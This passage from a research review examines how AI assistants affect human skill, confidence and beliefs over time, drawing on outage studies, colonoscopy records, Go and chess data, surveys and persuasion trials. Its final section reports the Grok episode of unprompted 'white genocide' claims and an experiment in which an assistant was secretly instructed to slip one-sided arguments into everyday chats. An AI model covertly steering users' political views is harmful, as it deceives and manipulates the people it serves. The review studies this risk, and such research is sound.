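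The model may underestimate how quickly skills return. If the accountant has to do her own depreciation schedules again, she may regain within days skills that took months to fade, and the gap would then include some of the older loss. The account-age result also doesn't fit the model, which predicts the same gap for new and long-standing users. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time, so that removing it changes more.

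A break can also make a loss look larger than it is. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users in South Korea kept diaries while they went without AI for four working days. They postponed tasks, accepted less polished writing and struggled to search the web efficiently. They often underestimated how long work would take without AI. One called themselves "a developer who can't even catch a bug", and all ten believed that AI had impeded their skills.

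Oh and colleagues argue that these disruptions aren't evidence of lost skill, because people had organised their work around instant help. That seems right for much of what the diaries describe. An accountant who lost her spreadsheet software for four days would also fall behind, however good she was at accounting. The misjudged working times are more relevant to drift, since they suggest that people had lost track of how fast they worked without the assistant. But the study had no comparison group, and people commonly underestimate how long tasks take anyway.

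People who put off work until the assistant returns can also look unable to do it alone. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, studied people who run automated cryptocurrency trading programs. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number releasing new programs fell by about a third. It was still low two days later but rebounded on the third day. Many had probably just waited, but anyone who looked only at the first day might conclude that they couldn't program without AI.

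### Adding tests of judgment

Researchers could turn a deactivation experiment into a test of judgment by adding probes, which are short tests repeated at intervals. If both groups began their breaks on the same day, everyone could take the first probe that day, without AI. Participants would predict their score, answer a fixed set of questions and rate their confidence in each answer. The test should supply all the necessary material so that slow web searching doesn't lower anyone's score. Both groups would take an equally difficult probe on day 14 and another at the follow-up, with AI blocked for everyone during each probe.

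Working without the assistant would disrupt both groups on the first day. If the fourteen-day group then improved more than the one-day group, the break would have helped their unaided judgment, although some of the gain might come from getting used to working alone. The table shows how to interpret the fourteen-day group's results relative to the one-day group's.

| Unassisted score | Predicted score | Likely meaning |
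|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises equally | Skill improved and people noticed |
| Rises | Unchanged | Skill improved and people didn't notice |
| Unchanged | Rises | People think better of themselves without good reason |
| Unchanged | Falls | People learned how much they had relied on AI |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No drift, or none that two weeks can reverse |

Researchers would also need assisted probes just before the break and on the day access returns, but not during the break, when people are supposed to go without the assistant. Both probes should use the same version of the assistant, with errors planted in some of its answers. People might come back better at catching these errors, or they might have lost some of their skill in working with the assistant.

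### Outages and Italy's ban

Assistants sometimes become unavailable because of an outage rather than an experiment. Wu's registry lists 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026. Outages affect even people who would never volunteer to give up AI, and users can't easily prepare for them. Researchers have mostly used outages to study how much people produce, but a few studies measure outcomes relevant to decisions.

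*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examined 21 ChatGPT outages during US stock-market hours, lasting about 100 minutes on average. During the outages, small investors made about 6% fewer trades than at the same times on the previous five trading days. Indirect measures of disagreement between investors rose, and the prices of different stocks moved together less. The paper concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike.

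Disagreement among investors returned quickly when ChatGPT went down, which suggests that their similar trading depended on live access to it. If they had adopted its way of thinking for good, they should have kept trading alike. But the data don't identify individual accounts, so ChatGPT users may have stopped trading while everyone else continued.

It is unclear whether investors made better decisions without ChatGPT. When ChatGPT was available, prices tended to fall after heavy selling by small investors and then recover within days, a sign of overreaction. This pattern was weaker during outages, though the differences mostly met only a lenient standard of statistical significance. However, purchases made during outages did worse over the next three days than purchases at other times. The study also cites earlier research on outages by Cheng and colleagues, who concluded that ChatGPT helps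 small investors trade on better information. According to SMU, the university that publicised that research, trading did not fall until about 30 minutes into an outage, so investors probably use ChatGPT to digest news rather than to place orders.

A longer interruption occurred in Italy, where OpenAI disabled ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 after the government objected to its handling of personal data, and restored it four weeks later (*Beyond Code*, 2025). In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts covering the same companies. During the ban, the Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecast accuracy fell. These effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-written.

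This is a real decline in decision quality, measured against companies' later earnings. But losing any useful tool would have the same effect, and ChatGPT had been available for only about four months. To find drift, researchers would need to compare the analysts' accuracy during the ban with their accuracy before ChatGPT existed. If accuracy returned to its earlier level, the analysts had lost only the tool's help.

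He also cites work by Even-Tov and colleagues on Italian investors. During the ban, their holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile, but their risk-adjusted returns didn't change. This again suggests the investors lost some immediate help with spreading risk.

The ban also didn't fully cut off access to AI assistants. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Italian programmers released less software for only the first two business days, probably because many then found ways around the block. The most determined users, who were probably also the heaviest, may therefore have gone without ChatGPT for only a few days of the four-week ban.

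The most favourable outage result comes from customer support. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace even when it was down. This suggests that they had learned from it, although faster answers to customers aren't necessarily better.

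## Professional records, panels and surveys

Few people will give up AI for months so that researchers can test them, but some professions already have records of people's decisions going back years. Hospitals record what doctors find in each examination, and databases of the board game Go contain professional games from as early as 1950. Researchers can use such records to compare decisions from before and after AI arrived, without recruiting anyone or relying on people's assessments of themselves. However, a lot besides AI changes over the same period, which makes it hard to tell which differences AI caused.

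### Colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. These systems do a much narrower job than a chat assistant, but they take over part of the doctor's searching, so the doctor's skill could fade through lack of practice.

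*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system then switched on or off automatically by date, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The paper compares 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% interval for the drop 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients in the two periods were comparable, then in about one of every 17 patients examined, doctors found no adenoma where they would have found one before.

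All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their careers averaged nearly 28 years. They found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before, but these are too rare for a firm comparison.

The most obvious objection is that a heavier workload may have left doctors tired or rushed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those done with AI. But Budzyń and colleagues trace most of the increase to Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than that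 count did.

The suspension strengthens a different objection, because patients from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, which barely changed the result. They were less able to account for the reason for the examination, because it was missing from the records of 37% of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

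The examinations done with AI make this hard to dismiss. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the 28.4% they had found unaided a few months earlier. In randomised trials, AI has typically raised detection rates by about eight percentage points. Perhaps the doctors' own searching had worsened so much that AI couldn't make up for it, or perhaps that winter's patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower detection with or without AI. Polish centres that hadn't introduced AI would have faced the same suspension, so their records could show how much of the fall had nothing to do with AI.

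The decline also varied a lot between centres. The later figures here follow from the counts in the study.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, unassisted | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, as we'd expect if those earlier rates had been partly luck (regression to the mean). Without Centre 3, the overall fall would be about 4.5 points, with an interval from roughly −9.5 to +0.6. Leaving out the centre with the largest fall is a harsh test, and rates did fall at all four centres, but the result depends heavily on Centre 3.

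Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose it in three months, and suggests that the doctors had changed their habits. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people may turn their attention to other parts, such as making sure that the camera has covered every fold of the bowel. That could be sensible while AI is on but work badly when it is off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials.

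### What happened in Norway and Japan

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their results can't show whether the change would last. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 millimetres across.

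| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group differed reliably from where it had started.

The uneven split of examinations between doctors mostly explains why the less experienced group seems to have kept part of its improvement. Three of the seven doctors, all with below-average detection rates, did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase. If each doctor's rate is given equal weight, the average goes from 31.8% before AI to 30.1% after it. Pedersen and colleagues also found practically no change using a statistical model that accounts for differences between doctors.

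For experienced doctors, the results don't rule out a lasting loss of about five points but make a much larger one unlikely. Two limitations make these results less reassuring. The doctors may have largely ignored the AI, since it didn't help them even when it was on and some found its alert sound disturbing. If so, they had little chance to become dependent on it. The measure also leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, and any loss may have been mainly in small growths.

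For the less experienced group, the last phase came about 17 months after the first, so improvement through ordinary practice could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline was real but that such a decline disappears some time after doctors stop using AI. In the minimal model, this would mean a noticeable weekly push *d* and a surviving share *r* well below 1. The Norwegian results fit that account, but they would fit equally well if AI had no effect on unaided skill in either country. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure the same doctors' unaided detection while they still use AI on other days and again after they stop.

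In a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a hospital centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors performed the 4,712 colonoscopies in the analysis. In rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who started with low rates showed no reliable change.

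*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the Japanese study, calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't deskill doctors. That claim is too strong because the study had no comparable doctors who never used AI, so nobody knows how much the good detectors would have improved without it. The editorial notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. It also says the Polish decline occurred especially among less experienced doctors, but the Polish study included only experienced ones.

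Together, these studies make a large, permanent loss of detection skill look unlikely. A smaller or temporary loss is still quite possible, particularly for doctors who rely heavily on AI.

### Seventy years of Go

Professional Go players mostly study with AI between games and then play without it, so their moves are a record of unassisted decisions.

Wins and losses can't tell us whether the profession as a whole has improved. If every player gets better by the same amount, they all go on winning as often as before. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, therefore used an outside benchmark. They took more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and scored each one with KataGo, a program that plays better than any human:

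decision quality = 100 − (win chance after KataGo's move − win chance after the player's move)

If KataGo's preferred move gives a 54% chance of winning and the player's move gives 51%, the player scores 97.

Scores improved little for 66 years. They rose sharply after March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and comparable programs were released over the following year. The average gain for an ordinary move was about 0.6 points of winning chance. No player could notice a gain that small in a single move. But the researchers studied the first 60 moves of each game, and a player makes about 30 of them. Against an opponent who hasn't improved, 30 such gains add up to about 18 points.

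An objective benchmark helps researchers detect slow change in two ways. They can average over many decisions to find a shift that is tiny in each one, and they can apply the same standard to every year, so they can be sure the standard hasn't changed. The accountant's employer has neither advantage, because the employer sees a modest number of her assisted answers and judges them while the assistant is changing too.

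The players also became more original. Shin and colleagues defined a novel move as the first in a game to make its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the database. After 2016, novel moves came earlier in games and improved by about 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 for other moves. Novel moves had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves before superhuman AI, and were only about 0.1 points worse afterwards.

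The players seem to have learned something they could apply to new positions, and not only memorised the AI's moves. Quality rose even among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose in moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game had reached a position that no professional in the database had faced before.

This is good evidence of a lasting gain in decision quality across a profession, because a sharp change after decades of near-stability is harder to explain away than a difference between two three-month periods. But there was no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, and the researchers didn't know which players used it. Other events after 2016, such as the pandemic's disruption of ordinary tournaments, may have contributed. The benchmark may also overrate players who adopt an AI's style, since KataGo can give a low score to a move that no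 human opponent could punish.

We also shouldn't expect the accountant's judgment to change in the same way as a professional Go player's. The Go player studies AI moves to play better without AI, and soon finds out whether it worked. The accountant uses AI to finish her work and may never have to do the same task alone.

### Chess players who ask for feedback

The Go records can't link an individual's improvement to that person's use of AI. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) comes closer, using data from Lichess, a free chess site. After a game, players can have a program far stronger than any human assess every move. The site shows whether somebody requested this analysis but not who, so the study uses games against computer opponents, where any request almost certainly came from the human player. The data cover 52,251 people and about 403,000 games.

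Players had about a 21% chance of seeking AI feedback on a game they had won, but only an 11% chance on one they had lost. Yet feedback seemed to help only when it was on losses. Each earlier analysis of a loss was associated with a 0.05-point increase in the accuracy of later moves, on a scale from 0 to 100, and each analysis of a win with a 0.05-point decrease. Overall, players who had used more AI feedback played no better.

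Riedl and Bogert argue that even the benefit from analysing losses isn't due to AI, because motivated players are more willing to examine their losses and would have improved by other means. To test this, they looked for influences on AI use that were unrelated to a player's motivation and chose two: whether the player had ever tried the feature before, and how many games other people analysed on the same day. With this correction, both the gain and the loss shrank to about zero.

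The correction works only if those two influences are unrelated to a player's motivation. How busy the feature is on a given day probably has little to do with one player's motivation. But players choose when to try it for the first time, and they may well explore a site's training tools just when they become keen to improve. If so, the method hasn't separated motivation from AI use. The safest conclusion is that a simple comparison of users and non-users can't be trusted, including in workplaces where the most ambitious people adopt AI first.

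The data also cover most individuals only briefly, though they span five years in total. Riedl and Bogert used at most 50 games per person, and playing 50 games took 53 days on average. A null effect over those games is weak evidence about what feedback does over several years.

The chess study also has a result about variety that seems to contradict the Go study. Players' openings became less varied, by 0.14 standard deviations, in the 15 days after site updates that concerned the analysis feature, but more varied after unrelated updates. Riedl and Bogert conclude that AI feedback makes players more alike. The evidence is rather indirect, because they identified the relevant updates by looking for the word "analysis" in the release notes, and such an update needn't change how much people learn from AI.

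The Go and chess findings could both be true. The Go researchers measured how early a game departs from everything played before it, while the chess researchers measured how much games from the same day differ from one another. A community could abandon its old habits and settle on a narrower set of new ones. Both kinds of change would be worth measuring in studies of belief drift, since people can become better informed and more alike at the same time.

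### A panel whose members keep changing

Few jobs produce a score for every decision. In a panel study, researchers instead question a group of people several times, which lets them measure confidence and habits as well as performance. This only works if the same people answer each time.

For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and then 23 respondents. Some people left and others joined between waves, and the researchers compared the percentages from each wave.

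The share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52.4% (11 of 21) to 95.7% (22 of 23). A change in who took part could produce this rise even if no one took up daily use. For example, if the 11 daily users stayed, the 10 others dropped out, and 12 new people joined, 11 of whom already used AI every day, the third wave would have 22 daily users out of 23.

I'd expect a real increase in this case, because AI use was growing almost everywhere. The same problem is much more serious for judgment, where we don't know what to expect. If people who struggle with mathematics become less likely to answer a survey that includes mathematics problems, average accuracy can rise even if each person's accuracy is falling.

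Hümmer and colleagues also report that people's belief in their answers exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 points on the hardest problem. This gap is not clear evidence of overconfidence, because the survey asked only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem whether they thought the answer was correct, so the belief figure may come from a smaller group than the accuracy figure. The researchers call the study exploratory, ran no statistical tests and had no comparison group. It usefully describes how one academic community was working with AI, but it can't establish that anyone's judgment drifted.

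### Following people for a year

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports a follow-up of 149 people who took part in a five-week experiment in summer 2024. Most of them talked to an AI assistant for at least ten minutes a day about matters such as stress and personal struggles, and the rest used AI as they normally would. A year later, 114 of the 149 answered another survey, a good return rate for such a long interval.

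The follow-up measured problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control and that interferes with other parts of their lives. People who reported stronger motives for using AI in 2024, even practical motives such as learning, tended to report more problematic use in 2025. What people used AI for in 2025 accounted for more of this link than how often they used it, and using AI to manage feelings was the main warning sign.

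The long gap matters because the experiment had found no measurable increase in dependence after five weeks, so a researcher who stopped there might have seen no reason to follow up. The gap also shows that the motives came before the 2025 answers, which a single survey can't show.

Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end of the year, so the study doesn't establish that the problem developed during that year. Some participants may already have had it in 2024. The researchers also asked about the purpose and frequency of use in the same survey as the outcome. Turning to AI for comfort may therefore be a result of feeling unable to control one's use, rather than a cause.

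Problematic use also doesn't measure judgment, because someone who finds it hard to stop using an assistant can still know how good their own decisions are, and a moderate user can become badly overconfident. To detect changes in judgment over a year, a panel would have to include questions with known answers in both 2024 and 2025.

Suh and colleagues mention two other year-long studies that are closer to working life. Kobiella and colleagues returned to knowledge workers after a year and found that they had moved from experimenting with AI to using it more selectively. Ehsan and colleagues followed cancer specialists and concluded that immediate performance gains could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgment. These results suggest that experience with AI can make people more discerning or more dependent, and that a study of several professions might find both.

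### Asking people how AI has changed them

Surveys are much cheaper than panels, and they can cover jobs in which nobody records how well people perform. The best-known example on this topic is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. Participants described 936 occasions when they had used AI at work. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task, and more critical thinking when they had more confidence in their own.

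Respondents reported their effort at only one point in time, so the survey is better evidence of how people divide their attention than of any lasting change in their ability to think critically. Lower effort may be reasonable when an assistant is good at a task. Even if people think less while using AI, they may think as well as ever without it.

A more basic difficulty is that people may not know how AI affects their work. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from their own software projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. As Dubach (2026) recounts, the programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed but believed it had made them 20% faster.

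For example, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. A programmer who believed that AI had cut the time by 20% would think the same task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. The programmers could have checked the 119 minutes against a clock, but they had to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI, and they greatly overestimated it.

To notice drift in herself, the accountant would have to make the same kind of comparison over a whole year. If skilled programmers can't do it for a task they finished an hour ago, we shouldn't expect her to manage it. The trial isn't itself evidence of drift, though, because it measured immediate effects on speed, which can change without any change in the quality of people's decisions.

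The slowdown result is also out of date as evidence about current AI tools. According to Dubach, METR's later experiment used newer tools and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The table gives the estimated change in working time when AI was allowed, so negative numbers mean faster work.

| Programmers | Change in time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early-2025 trial | +19% | not given here |
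| Same programmers, later study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits, later study | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks AI probably sped people up by late 2025, and that the true gain could be much larger than these estimates. Many programmers held back from the study the tasks they least wanted to do without AI, and AI may help most with those tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many programmers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each one no longer has a clear meaning.

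The update doesn't show that people have become better at judging AI's effect on them. If the returning programmers still believed that AI made them 20% faster, the gap between belief and reality would have shrunk from 39 points to 2 only because the tools had improved. They would have given the same answer to a survey about speed in both periods, even though AI's actual effect on their speed had changed by 37 points.

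### What people can and can't report

Self-reports are still useful. Researchers can only learn how sure the accountant feels, whether she enjoys her work less or whether an AI-assisted report feels like her own by asking her. She can also report habits reasonably well, such as whether she drafts an answer before consulting the assistant, although conversation logs could give a more exact count. If her answers change over a year, something about her experience has probably changed, provided she still uses the rating scale in the same way.

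People can't report a loss of accuracy that they haven't noticed. Suppose two colleagues were each 70% confident in their unaided answers in January and got 70% of them right. In December, both are 76% confident, but the first gets 76% right and the second gets 64%. If a survey asks whether they have become more confident over the year, both will truthfully say yes, so their answers won't reveal that the second has got worse while thinking she has improved.

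Larger surveys don't solve this problem. Surveying ten thousand accountants could show very precisely how much their confidence has risen, but not how much of that rise was justified. Even a short test with known answers, taken without AI by a few hundred of them, would begin to separate justified from unjustified confidence.

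## Persuasion over weeks of ordinary chatbot use

To find out whether an assistant has changed the accountant's support for a wealth tax, researchers have to compare her with similar people whose assistant didn't take a side. Researchers have often made this kind of comparison for a single conversation, but rarely for weeks of ordinary use.

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, use this episode to illustrate the common fear that a company could steer what millions of people believe by changing a chatbot's instructions. Grok's insertions were easy to spot, but people might take much longer to notice if a chatbot gave its opinion only when the subject came up.

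### What a single conversation leaves out

Chatbots can change people's political views when people discuss politics with them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed a political opinion with a language model for about nine minutes. The conversation shifted their views 41% to 52% more than a written message from the same model did.

Experiments like this may overstate a chatbot's influence in daily life because the researchers pay people to discuss a topic they might never have raised. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate two steps that persuasion requires, an idea they take from the political scientist John Zaller. People have to receive an argument, and then they have to accept it. As a rough formula:

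delivered effect = share of people who receive the argument × average effect on those who receive it

A survey experiment sets the first term to nearly 1 and measures the second. The same caution applies to pre-release manipulation tests that begin with a persuasive conversation.

Velez and colleagues give reasons why the experiments could also understate a chatbot's influence. Participants talk to an unfamiliar chatbot, while the accountant has used hers for a year and may trust it more. Her assistant may also remember what she has told it and adapt its arguments to her. It could return to the subject every week, whereas most experiments allow only one conversation.

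### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

Velez and colleagues built their own chat assistant, with web search, file uploads and a phone app, so they could control its instructions. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences from their usual assistant. For the first four weeks, everyone used the new assistant for tasks such as planning trips and checking facts, and their trust in it rose slightly.

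The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.
- 1,106 people had an unmodified assistant.
- 632 people also had an unmodified assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

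Under the secret instructions, the assistant was to mention basic income in passing when a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, and add a sentence or two for or against it. It could do this only once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted naturally. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to many everyday subjects. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

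About 81% of each group took the final survey, which measured support for basic income with three questions. The table gives the average shift towards the side the assistant argued for.

| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
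| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Time of measurement | End of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |

The covert effect passed the one-sided test that the researchers had registered in advance, but its interval starts at almost exactly zero. The one-point change in support for monthly payments is even less certain, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

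Weak persuasive ability can't explain the small covert effect. In a separate experiment, the two language models behind the assistant moved people's views of basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single open conversation.

The comparison in the table somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, before it could fade. They had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 lasted.

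The researchers also asked one of the three questions in seven weekly surveys during the trial. The estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023, with no clear trend. An effect that rose steadily to 0.034 would have grown by only about 0.004 a week, far too little for these surveys to detect. But the trial is evidence against rapid accumulation. In the minimal model, even if half of the accumulated effect faded every week, a weekly push of 0.05 would have produced an effect of about 0.10 after eight weeks, which is above the top of the interval.

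### Few people heard the argument

Participants in the covert group had about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks. On average, the assistant mentioned basic income in about two of them.

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the group to come across the topic at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then put an economics story at the top of each user's daily news digest, and a week later added suggested conversation topics about money and the economy. By the end, 60% of the covert group had come across the topic. The researchers estimate that without these changes it would have taken another 11 weeks to reach as many people.

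When the assistant mentioned basic income, it often acknowledged the benefits before criticising the policy, and some of its remarks were too balanced to count as taking a side. Only 44% of the covert group ever had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side.

Arguments against basic income were especially hard to fit in. This led to an odd reversal between people who started out supporting the policy and people who started out opposing it:

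| Starting view | Moved by covert arguments | Moved by one open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Supported basic income | 0.022 | 0.42 |
| Opposed basic income | 0.057 | 0.22 |

Supporters were easier to persuade in an open conversation, but the covert assistant moved them less. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the covert estimates are imprecise. Still, it illustrates that a persuasion score from an open conversation may reveal little about what an assistant does in daily use.

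### The effect on people who were reached

If rarity were the whole explanation, people who did hear the argument should have moved about as much as people in the open conversation. We can't check this by comparing those who heard it with those who didn't, because people who talk to an assistant about jobs and taxes may already be changing their views for other reasons. Velez and colleagues instead divided the average effect of assignment by the increase in exposure that assignment caused. They counted someone as exposed if the assistant had argued its assigned side in at least one conversation. Among people who took the final survey, assignment raised that share by 51 percentage points:

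effect on those reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.068 standard deviations

This calculation assumes that the secret instructions affected people only through those conversations. If the more balanced mentions also moved some people, 0.068 is too high.

Even if the assistant had reached everyone, the covert conversations would have had about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Some of that difference probably comes from the arguments themselves. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one. Some may also come from the effect fading, since many people heard the argument weeks before the final survey.

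Velez and colleagues also report a higher estimate of 0.14 for the 24% of respondents who had an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before they took the survey. An opening is a message from the user that could have led the covert assistant to raise the topic. People with the unmodified assistant had such openings too, so the researchers could compare similar people in both groups.

| Respondents included | Share of all respondents | Effect of assignment | Effect on those reached |
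|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| Opening in the last 7 days | 71% | 0.059 | 0.087 |
| Opening in the last 24 hours | 24% | 0.099 | 0.14 |

The pattern fits an effect that is strongest at first and then fades, but it could also arise if people who often discussed the economy were more receptive to the argument. Many of the people behind the 0.14 had probably not heard an argument that day, since over the whole trial the assistant raised basic income in only about 11% of the covert group's conversations that contained an opening. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing the results and warn against treating it as causal. The 0.068 from the analysis they planned in advance is the better estimate for those reached, and even 0.14 is well below 0.36.

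It is also unclear whether hearing the argument more often made a difference. Following a plan made before the trial's results came in, the researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the assistant. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the third with the fewest had 0.78. The covert effect was no larger in the first group. However, if every persuasive conversation had the same small effect, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too little for this test to detect reliably.

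### How long persuasion lasts

Before the main trial, Velez and colleagues ran a side experiment that followed people for longer. For nine days in July 2026, they randomly instructed the assistant either to argue that social media is beneficial or to give both sides in conversations about social media and mental health. They also paid participants to discuss the subject, which removed nearly all the difficulty of reaching people.

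While the instructions were active, the one-sided assistant moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, and about nine weeks later it was close to zero. In the minimal model, where the same share *r* of an effect survives each week, the first three weeks imply an *r* of about 0.84. The first figure is 0.173 in the table, which uses the researchers' common scale for all the surveys.

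| Weeks since the first measurement | Measured effect | Predicted with *r* = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.071 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.059 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.049 |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| About 9 | 0.027 | 0.034 |

Constant weekly retention fits these measurements well, but their standard errors, about 0.04 each, are too large to rule out other patterns, such as a quick drop followed by a long plateau. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports a similar rate, with 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remaining after one month. This corresponds to a weekly retention *r* of about 0.8.

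The share of a persuasive effect that remains does not stay constant over longer periods. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were better than human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, at changing people's views on UK policies. The researchers asked participants for their views again 5 to 10 months after the conversations (a median of 10), and 2,782 people answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, so about 14% of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

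Most of the AI's effect had faded, but more remained than the short-term rates predict. With an *r* of 0.84, only about 0.3 points would have remained after five months and almost nothing after ten. For 14% to remain after ten months at a constant rate, *r* would have to be about 0.96. Roughly 82% of the effect would then have remained after one month, about twice the share measured in the earlier experiment.

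The simplest explanation is that most of a change in opinion fades within weeks and a small part lasts. Perhaps people forget most of the arguments but remember one fact that impressed them. The results at one month and ten months roughly fit a model in which 14% of each push lasts and the rest fades with an *r* of 0.75. Under that model, the drift after a year of weekly pushes would be about 11 times the size of a single push. With a constant *r* of 0.8, it would level off at 5 times.

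That calculation combines different experiments and assumes that the fiftieth argument works as well as the first, which seems unlikely if the assistant repeats itself. The lasting share is also uncertain, because the interval around the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3 and the researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

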